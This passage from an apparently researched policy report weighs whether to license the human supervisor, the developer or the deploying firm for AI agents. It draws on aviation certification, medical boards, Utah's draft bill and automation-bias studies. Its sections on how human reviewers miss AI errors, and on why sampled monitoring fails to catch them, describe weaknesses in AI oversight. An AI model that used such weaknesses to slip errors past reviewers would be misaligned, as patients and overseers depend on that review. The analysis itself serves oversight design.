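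This work is good evidence that the software meets its requirements. Nobody has measured whether Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, so the case for the method rests mainly on its record in service. Software can also comply with DO-178C and still be unsafe if its requirements are wrong. Engineers have to catch those mistakes when they assess the aircraft as a whole, and Boeing's engineers failed to do so.

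### The 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The pilots on both flights held valid licences and type ratings, and the FAA had approved the aircraft only in March 2017.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a type certificate first issued in 1967. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an old design generally has to bring the affected areas up to current standards, but it can keep to older standards elsewhere. The MAX kept an older system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the MAX similar to earlier 737s, because pilots who already flew those aircraft would need only a short computer course to fly the new one. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator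 training.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, assuming that pilots would recognise it within seconds and follow a procedure they already knew. If Boeing had classed it as "catastrophic", the rule on single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee.

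US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. These employees know the design well, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. The FAA delegated much of the review of the MAX to Boeing. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, so most MAX pilots did not know the system existed.

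On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times. The captain kept counteracting it until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit helped them realise they should cut power to the motor that moved the tail.

After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of that procedure and let the MAX keep flying. That December, it estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

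The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't overpower the pilots, who must train for it in a simulator. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year. Boeing kept its type and production certificates throughout. The threat to withdraw them for good was never very credible, because doing so would have hurt airlines and passengers around the world.

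In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and it requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. The Act also led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer documentation of failures and of how quickly pilots respond to them. A manufacturer that relies on the crew to contain a failure should verify, with pilots and human-factors specialists, that the crew would notice it and could reasonably be expected to act in time. In April 2024, partly to meet a demand from Congress, the FAA also issued a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run formal systems for finding and managing safety risks.

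The MAX is strong evidence against relying on the supervising human alone. Licensing the pilots could not protect passengers from a system that the manufacturer had left out of the manual. The case also points to a risk in licensing AI developers, because an AI regulator would probably depend on the developers' engineers at least as heavily as the FAA depended on Boeing's.

### Machine learning in the cockpit

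Under DO-178C, developers write down what the software should do and then write code that does it. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, and nobody can trace any of its millions of numerical settings back to a written requirement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to this change in method.

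The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to fill the gap with evidence about the data and the training. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether they represent real operating conditions, and whether the model copes with cases it has not seen. EASA also sorts AI into four levels by the part people play:

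- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

As an exception, the same paper says that an aviation company's AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool itself should qualify, to a standard that depends on the risk. Under this test, the physician's supervision in the lisinopril case could not replace approval of the agent, because she did not verify every renewal. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own. It says regulators should ask who remains responsible when automation is advanced, but does not answer the question.

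Most of the European framework is still in draft. EASA has applied earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, requirements written for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover. In November 2025, it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to Level 3, where the human may be far away or absent, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

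The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap works within the existing certification system. It separates models that engineers train and then freeze from models that keep learning in service, which are much harder to approve because their behaviour can change after the tests. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, since this can obscure which people are responsible. This approach is quite different from giving an AI agent a pilot's licence.

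### Drones without licensed pilots

The FAA has nonetheless proposed letting some drones fly without licensed pilots. Under the current rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, a remote pilot must pass a knowledge test and keep the drone in sight unless given special permission. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make out-of-sight flights routine for deliveries, farming, surveying and other work, with drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load.

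According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, explains that a coordinator could give simple commands, such as a change of height or heading, but could not steer with a joystick. The coordinator would need only five hours' recent experience with that model of drone. If the manufacturer's approved instructions did not call for a coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody watching it.

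DroneXL quotes the FAA as saying that these drones depend on their systems for safety far more than on human control. The FAA therefore wants to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations". The company would have to make sure that its staff were competent, and the law firm Pillsbury also reads the proposal as making the company responsible for compliance. Lower-risk operators would need a permit. Those with larger fleets or heavier or faster drones would need an operating certificate, a training programme and a formal safety management system.

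The proposal would also let drones fly without traditional airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would instead test them against industry standards. The FAA would keep flights at or below 400 feet, approve each area of operation and forbid flights over large open-air gatherings. It can drop the pilot's licence partly because it would control so tightly where the drones fly. Operators would also have to record every flight and report any that caused more than $500 of damage.

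The main dispute is over whether drones must avoid all other aircraft. A pilot is expected to look out for anything in her path, but the proposed rule would require some crewed aircraft to give way to drones if those aircraft do not broadcast their position. AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. The lisinopril case raises a similar problem. An agent that cannot read scanned letters is safe only if every hospital sends its letters in another form, and the hospitals never agreed to that.

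Part 108 is still only a proposal, so nobody yet has any experience of how well the company-based system works under it. On 10 July 2026 the final version went to the White House office that reviews regulations. It was still there on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The FAA had reopened public comment in January on which aircraft should give way. Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will avoid collisions, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

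### From aircraft to AI agents

Much of this chain has a counterpart in AI. A type certificate would cover the model, or the agent built on it, as the developer supplies it. The deploying firm would take the airline's place and the supervising human the pilot's. The equivalent of a type rating would be training in the known weaknesses of one particular agent. The production certificate would matter less, since copies of software are identical. An equivalent of the airworthiness certificate would matter more, because each clinic configures the agent differently, while airlines that buy the same 737 do not rewire its flight controls.

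In the lisinopril case, a physician trained on that product would have known to look for scanned letters herself. Such training would not require the agent to hold a licence.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker when an agent's tasks are open-ended. A safety assessment starts from a list of what each system does and how it can fail, and the one-in-a-billion figure assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures. A general-purpose agent in a clinic might renew a prescription, answer a question about side effects and write to an insurer. Nobody can list all the ways that work could go wrong. Even grading the severity of one mistake is difficult, because the same omission from a letter may be harmless for one patient and fatal for another.

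The manufacturer also states fixed operating limits for an aircraft, including its maximum speed, weight and altitude, and instruments warn the pilot when she approaches some of them. "Routine requests from stable patients" is a limit on an AI agent, but no instrument measures whether a request falls within it. The woman who took lisinopril appeared stable in every record the agent could read.

Frequent updates would also make AI models harder to certify. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval for changes to its design, and an airliner may fly for years with much the same software. AI developers often replace their models within months, so a regulator that reviewed each version as slowly as the FAA reviews an aircraft would usually be approving an obsolete product. Reviewing only the changes would be quicker, but it also has risks, since the MAX was a change to an approved design.

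A narrow agent would fit the aviation model much better than a general assistant. A developer could build one that renews only 20 named drugs at unchanged doses, refuses if a recent blood test is missing, and runs on a model frozen for a year. A regulator could list most of its dangerous failures and check its limits at each clinic. The regulator could not do this for a general assistant with access to the same records, even if both ran on the same model.

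## The case for licensing the supervising human

The main US physicians' organisations oppose licensing AI to practise medicine. They want a licensed physician to remain answerable for whatever an agent does, so a clinic would need a physician to supervise even a narrow, well-tested renewal agent. A US financial regulator and some legal scholars also want to license people, but they start with the engineers who build the system.

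### Why a person should hold the licence

By November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, had a policy that ruled out licensing AI as a physician. In June its delegates had voted that AI tools should work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026). During the debate, one delegate described an AI program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin result of 11.2 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes.

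The argument for licensing the supervising human is that a regulator can question and discipline a person. A medical board can ask a physician why she renewed a drug and check her answer against the patient's file before it sanctions her. In Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), the physician Azra Bihorac argues that a licence binds "a person who can be examined, disciplined and asked to explain a choice". An AI model can explain a decision on request, but the explanation may not describe what led to the decision. An agent has no career to lose, so the threat of suspension gives it no reason to take more care.

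A licensed professional has duties that her employer cannot cancel. If a clinic told a physician to approve 140 prescription renewals in an afternoon, she could refuse and point out that she might lose her licence. If the clinic wanted an AI agent to approve renewals faster, it might only have to change the agent's settings.

On 30 July 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and ten other organisations, including several health-care and labour groups, wrote to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US physicians. They asked it to press those boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed whether the systems were lawful and safe. "No software application holds a medical license," they wrote (Public Citizen, 2026). They worried that managers who wanted speed would turn supervision into rubber-stamping, so they argued that boards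 should demand records of when clinicians override or reject an AI's output, and should not assume that oversight exists just because a physician's name is attached to the system.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, had written to Utah's medical licensing board a month earlier about a pilot in which AI helps to renew prescriptions. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still authorised every renewal in November. The pilot had continued even though the board recommended suspending it in April. ACP (2026) objected to the plan to eventually drop the practitioner's sign-off. It argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that frequent agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself establish that the AI is safe to use alone.

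FSMB has moved more gradually. Its ethics committee's guidance emphasised human accountability when physicians use AI (FSMB, 2024). In May 2026, it set up a workgroup to draft recommendations on AI tools, especially those that work with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). In November, it published a joint report with the AMA, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*. FSMB's chief executive, Humayun Chaudhry, said that patients have a right to know who is responsible for a medical decision (葉, 2026, *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制*). The workgroup planned to release draft guidance for comment in December and seek a vote in April 2027.

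*Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) reported on 8 December that the Federation of State Medical Boards was pressing for doctor-level standards for AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions. State boards can adopt or ignore its recommendations. A doctor-level standard for the AI would go beyond licensing the supervisor, since someone would also have to judge whether the AI met it. Similarly, the American Medical Association's October 2026 governance framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to run an AI system in a defined clinical role, but states that this is not a licence to practise medicine.

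Some physicians wanted a stricter position. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June, delegates passed a policy directing the AMA to study such licences.

### Licensing the people who build the system

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, applies the same idea to trading software. A rule announced in its Regulatory Notice 16-21, which took effect in January 2017, requires employees to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a stock-trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work from day to day. This registration is in substance a licence, because people must pass an exam before they may do the job.

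FINRA's rule is meant to ensure that each firm has at least one identifiable person who understands both the trading strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the product will comply with the law. That person can answer FINRA's questions, and FINRA can bar her from the industry. The rule doesn't cover every programmer who works on the algorithm.

The exam mostly covers trading rules and record-keeping, so it is weak evidence that someone can build reliable software. In 2012, before the rule existed, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. A test on trading rules would not have prevented that mistake. The rule also applies only to people who work for FINRA's member firms. If a hospital regulator copied it, the engineers at an outside AI developer would not be covered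 unless the law included them too.

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would have to complete training and meet technical standards that the profession sets for each field, and those who fell short could face malpractice claims. Sharma wants to shift some control over design from companies to engineers. If a manager wanted to release an unsafe product, an engineer could refuse, as a physician can refuse to approve a prescription.

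This would cover decisions that no physician can influence, such as whether an agent stops when a file contains unread documents. But hundreds of people work on a large model, and it may be impossible to trace one bad renewal to any of them. Malpractice law also compares a professional with what competent colleagues would have done. AI engineers change their methods so often that a court might struggle to find a settled practice for comparison.

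### Utah's draft definition of supervision

If the supervising human is to hold the only licence, the law has to define supervision. On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with State Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted a draft bill that tries to do so. The bill is meant for the 2027 legislative session and had no number by 1 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The office calls the text "not set in stone".

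The draft sorts clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides:

| Class | What the system does | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis | A licensed provider must decide before any clinical action |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it | An approved written protocol and an agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | An agreement with the state |

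The agreement is Utah's form of regulatory sandbox, a temporary contract under which the state can relax penalties for one company. The state audits the company regularly. Under the draft, no such agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

Meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. The provider must also have the authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not count:

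- checking only a sample of the outputs;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- verifying only that the software worked, or only that the paperwork is filled in;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- relying on a clinician who is too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge each output.

The supervision in the lisinopril case would fail this definition in several ways. The agent renewed the prescription first, the renewal stood unless the physician overruled it, and she had about 140 others to consider. The clinic could therefore run that agent only under a sandbox agreement.

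When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft treats anyone who controls the system as a health-care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone else with the formal or practical power to deploy, set up, steer, limit or switch off the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The clinic in the lisinopril case would probably qualify, because it decided which records the agent could read. The physician might argue that she didn't control the agent, because she could overrule single renewals but couldn't change how it worked.

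Health-care facilities would also have to keep a written record for each AI tool, covering:

- which version is running;
- which class it belongs to;
- which patients it is used on;
- who may act on its output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it;
- who is told when it fails;
- who answers legal claims.

The state would enforce these duties through the facility's licence. A hospital could not require physicians to use the tool as a condition of employment, which would give some protection to those who distrust it.

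The draft therefore treats a clinician's licence as sufficient only when she makes the decision before anything happens to the patient. For faster systems, it relies on the companies that control them. In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that it wants responsibility to fall on whoever made the decision, "rather than on whoever is easiest to name".

### Whether reviewers catch errors

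Even a review that meets Utah's definition protects patients only if the clinician notices when the output is wrong. In its letter, the ACP warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, and several experiments have measured it.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a renewal queue. Twenty primary-care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. On average the physicians missed about two-thirds of those errors, and they sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because they knew that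 researchers were watching.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists, all qualified to do the work without AI, to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

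Training in AI has not solved the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but half received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. That half averaged 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the physicians who received sound advice.

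Another proposed remedy is for the AI to show its reasons. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians, who assessed patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI they were right 73 per cent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered that by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers added images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, the loss was still about 9 points. Some of the highlighted areas were unrelated to the disease, but many clinicians did not treat that as a warning.

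These experiments may overstate how well reviewers would do in practice, because the researchers planted errors in a large share of the cases. A good agent makes far fewer mistakes, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. The exact figures won't carry over to reviewing renewals, but as an agent improves, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

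Reviewers can also lose the skill that qualified them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients. A few months afterwards, the figure for examinations without AI was 22 per cent. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a licence earned before AI arrived gradually becomes weaker evidence that its holder can supervise AI.

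Human review still catches some errors. In the study of patient messages, the physicians caught about a third of the planted errors, whereas an agent working alone would have sent them all. But licensing only the supervisor assumes that a qualified person who can reject an output will usually reject a bad one, and the experiments undermine that assumption.

### How much one person can review

Review also takes time. The table is based on the assumption that a reviewer spends six hours a day solely on review and that a company's agent produces 10,000 outputs a day.

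| Time per output | Outputs one person can judge in a day | Reviewers needed for 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 720 | 14 |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 56 |
| 5 minutes | 72 | 139 |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 278 |

In the lisinopril case, a physician who spent a four-hour afternoon on 140 renewals would have 103 seconds for each. That may be long enough to read the medication list, but she would also need to open the scanned letters to find the specialist's warning. At five minutes each, the renewals would take her 11 hours and 40 minutes.

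Cost pushes clinics towards the shorter reviews at the top of the table. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50 and a 30-second glance costs $1.25. A clinic that bought the agent to save physicians' time will be reluctant to pay for the longer review, especially since most renewals are sound and the extra minutes usually turn up nothing. The problem is worse for longer work. If a lawyer needs an hour to check a research memo, she can review only six a day, however fast the agent writes them.

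The number of errors that get through depends on both the reviewers' time and their attention. Suppose an agent gets one renewal in a hundred wrong and reviewers catch a third of the errors, as the physicians in the messaging study did. Of 10,000 renewals a day, 100 would be wrong and about 67 would reach patients, even though a licensed physician had approved every one.

### Who takes the blame

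On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, she had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

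The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it could not classify someone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian. When it finally detected the danger, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking and stopped putting a second employee on board.

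The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for having weak safety procedures, overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that nearly always works. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

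The case gives some support to those who favour licensing people. An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time, and prosecutors had a person they could hold to account. But the conviction did not address Uber's decisions to delay braking and to do without a second employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame and protects the company and its technology, much as the front of a car absorbs the damage in a crash.

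A supervisor can also face blame for disagreeing with the machine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 652 adults to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. Nonalgorithmic reports that 56.3 per cent sided with the patient when the case involved no AI. That rose to 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had still missed it. It dropped to 48.8 per cent when the researchers told participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

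The participants judged a written case without hearing witnesses or debating with other jurors, so a real trial might go differently. In every version the radiologist had missed something real, so the results don't show how jurors would treat one who rightly dismissed a false alarm. Still, a physician who knew these results would have a reason to go along with the AI when she was unsure, even though she is there to provide independent judgement. Courts could reduce that pressure by telling jurors how often the system is wrong.

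Utah's draft could give clinicians another reason to agree with the AI. It would presume that a clinician who follows a wrong output met the standard of care, unless the patient's lawyer showed that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. That is fair to a clinician who could not have known the output was wrong. But she would get no similar presumption for rejecting an output that turned out to be right, so agreeing would often be safer for her.

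A later study by Bernstein's group suggests that it is better for radiologists to read a scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. About 75 per cent of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the flag, compared with 53 per cent when she had also read it beforehand. Reading first also lets her form her own view before the AI can influence it, though it means she has to read each scan twice.

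### Supervisors at a distance

Driverless-taxi companies have since taken the supervisor out of the car. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a path. The assistant does not steer, and the car can reject the suggestion. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines. Waymo required assistants to hold a driving licence but accepted Philippine ones.

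One person can cover so many cars because each car's software determines when to request help. The assistant therefore can't catch an error that the software doesn't detect, and may make new ones. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent an assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to a preliminary NTSB report.

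Licensing rules for people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely differ widely. California's 2018 testing rules required remote operators to hold the class of driving licence that matched the vehicle. Under a 2022 German regulation, the person who provides "technical supervision" of a driverless vehicle also needs a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and special training. An ordinary driving test measures whether someone can control a car. The German requirements are closer to the job of a remote assistant, who has to understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds and know how the software will use her answer.

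### What would make supervision work better

Those who favour licensing the supervisor can accept most of this evidence and reply that it is evidence against careless supervision. They would limit how much each supervisor reviews, direct her attention to the riskiest cases and license her specifically for oversight.

The United States already does something similar for the laboratory staff who check microscope slides for signs of cervical cancer. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked screeners, some paid by the slide, were missing cancers. One person may now examine at most 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or just under five minutes a slide at that limit. The laboratory must set a lower limit for anyone whose performance calls for it. A qualified colleague must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the cases judged normal, including some from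 high-risk patients. Each screener takes a yearly test on real slides and must stop screening if she keeps failing.

A similar cap on AI review would reduce the number of renewals the physician reviews in an afternoon in the lisinopril case from 140 to about 50. The clinic would then have to hire more physicians or renew fewer prescriptions through the agent. Either would give up part of the saving, though the agent could still collect the records and prepare each decision.

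There is also good evidence for assigning more reviewers to riskier cases. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) had an AI score mammograms for the likelihood of cancer. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one read the rest, while in the comparison group two radiologists read nearly every scan. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not support leaving low-risk cases unread.

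Leaving them unread would be riskier with an agent whose blind spots also affect the risk score. The patient in the lisinopril case, for example, would probably have received a low score. Random checks would eventually uncover such a fault, but if the agent made one bad renewal a day and a physician checked 5 per cent of all renewals perfectly, she would take 20 working days on average to find the first. By then, 19 other patients would have received a wrong prescription. Utah's drafters therefore had good reason not to count sampling as review, though it is still useful for auditing the agent.

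An oversight licence would need its own exam. Slides from the State of Utah about a work group that advises its medical board list the lack of any framework for competency, scope or oversight as a regulatory gap. One possible model is airport security, where authorities insert images of weapons into the X-rays that staff check and record how many each person finds. A clinic could similarly plant known errors among its prescription renewals and remove them before they reached a pharmacy. This would measure how well reviewers catch errors, and seeing errors more often should help them stay alert. Rating one person reliably would take many planted errors, because a physician who caught 18 out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

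These measures would make the supervisor's licence worth much more than it is now, but a physician can't carry them out by herself. The limit on cervical-cancer slides is enforced through the laboratory, which needs its own federal certificate and must keep count of the slides each person examines. A screener's qualification alone would not stop her employer from giving her 300 slides. Similarly, the clinic decides how many renewals each physician reviews, which records she can see and whether anyone plants test errors in her queue.

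## The case for licensing the firm that deploys the agent

A physician who supervises an AI agent works within limits that her employer sets. In the lisinopril case, the clinic chose the agent's task, the records it could read and the number of renewals that one physician had to check. Supporters of licensing the deploying firm want a regulator to examine decisions like these and hold the firm responsible for them. Utah's draft bill would do something similar by treating whoever controls a fast-acting system as a health-care provider.

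The firm is also better placed than its staff to notice a pattern. Suppose the agent makes five bad renewals a year at a clinic with five physicians. Each physician might see one and put it down to bad luck, while the clinic receives all five complaints and can look for a common cause. The clinic also has the money to fix the fault. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Here, that was probably the clinic, which only had to give the agent access to the scanned letters.

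A firm's licence can also stay in force when its staff and software change. Physicians change jobs, and developers often replace a model within months. An airline keeps its operating certificate when it retires one type of aircraft and buys another, although the FAA must approve the new type for its fleet. A licensed clinic could change models in the same way, if the regulator required it to report the change and test the new system.

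### Two English law firms built on software

England already licenses law firms, so its Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) could authorise AI-driven ones without a new law. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client uploads an invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is within the time limit and whether the debtor is solvent. It can then write a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, issue the claim and prepare the papers for trial, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

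The application took eight months. The SRA asked how Garfield would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also set or accepted several limits. The system cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Garfield had to watch its first claims more closely than later ones. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

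Garfield's founder, the litigator Philip Young, began by checking the documents the system generated in live claims, and planned to switch to a sample chosen by risk. According to Thomas (2026), in *UK’s SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms*, a lawyer still checked documents written with a language model before they went out in April 2026. Young said that lawyers rarely changed anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". But few corrections could also mean that the lawyers have stopped reading closely. Garfield could test for this by planting errors.

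According to Scottish Legal News' *AI law firm wins first court case after landmark trial*, the system has since prepared the letters, witness statements and trial bundle for a freelancer who recovered £7,000 at Wandsworth County Court, where a human barrister argued the case.

LawFairy (2026) announced its own authorisation on 24 February 2026. It assesses whether people qualify for British visas and citizenship, and it works differently from Garfield. Its founder, Raj Panasar, wrote the immigration rules into the software as fixed decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same result. The Law Gazette called this an apparent return to the "expert system", an older kind of AI. Generative AI helps run the interface but does not decide the legal conclusions.

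Panasar said that the SRA's decision depended on understanding that the rules were built into the system and that anyone could audit its decisions. According to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, he also said that immigration lawyers and others had tested the system thousands of times, so it needed no ongoing supervision. The SRA told Thomas that it had authorised LawFairy in the same way as any other law firm.

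LawFairy's first completed consumer case shows some of what fixed rules can and can't do. A Swiss man's adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. For £149, LawFairy identified the right one and referred him to an outside solicitor, who found further unresolved issues and saw the application through to approval (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). LawFairy does not plan to give the kind of advice the solicitor gave.

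Sönke Lund, who chairs an AI working group at the International Bar Association, warned that encoded rules may miss an exception or a point that calls for discretion. He also doubted whether complaints systems were ready for cases in which no lawyer had exercised judgement. Licensing the firm helps with the second problem, because a dissatisfied client can complain about the firm to England's Legal Ombudsman without identifying a lawyer who made the mistake.

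Individuals still matter under this system. In *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others*, decided on 31 March 2026, the Court of Appeal held that unqualified staff may handle litigation on behalf of an authorised person, such as a solicitor, who supervises them properly and keeps responsibility for the work. For routine tasks, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the work may be enough. The ruling gives some support to Garfield's plan to check only a sample, although it covers people and a court might treat software differently. Utah's draft, by contrast, would not count sampling as review.

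### A new kind of medical provider

Many US states forbid companies to practise medicine, so licensing a firm to practise there would take new legislation. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, is a model bill for that purpose. The institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions that year, but neither state passed one.

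The act would license companies as a new class of health-care provider called an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". A company would need this licence to run any AI that treats patients without supervision, and most AI that acts under a clinician's supervision. The agent in the lisinopril case would fall into the supervised group, because it renewed drugs for a chronic condition while a physician could intervene.

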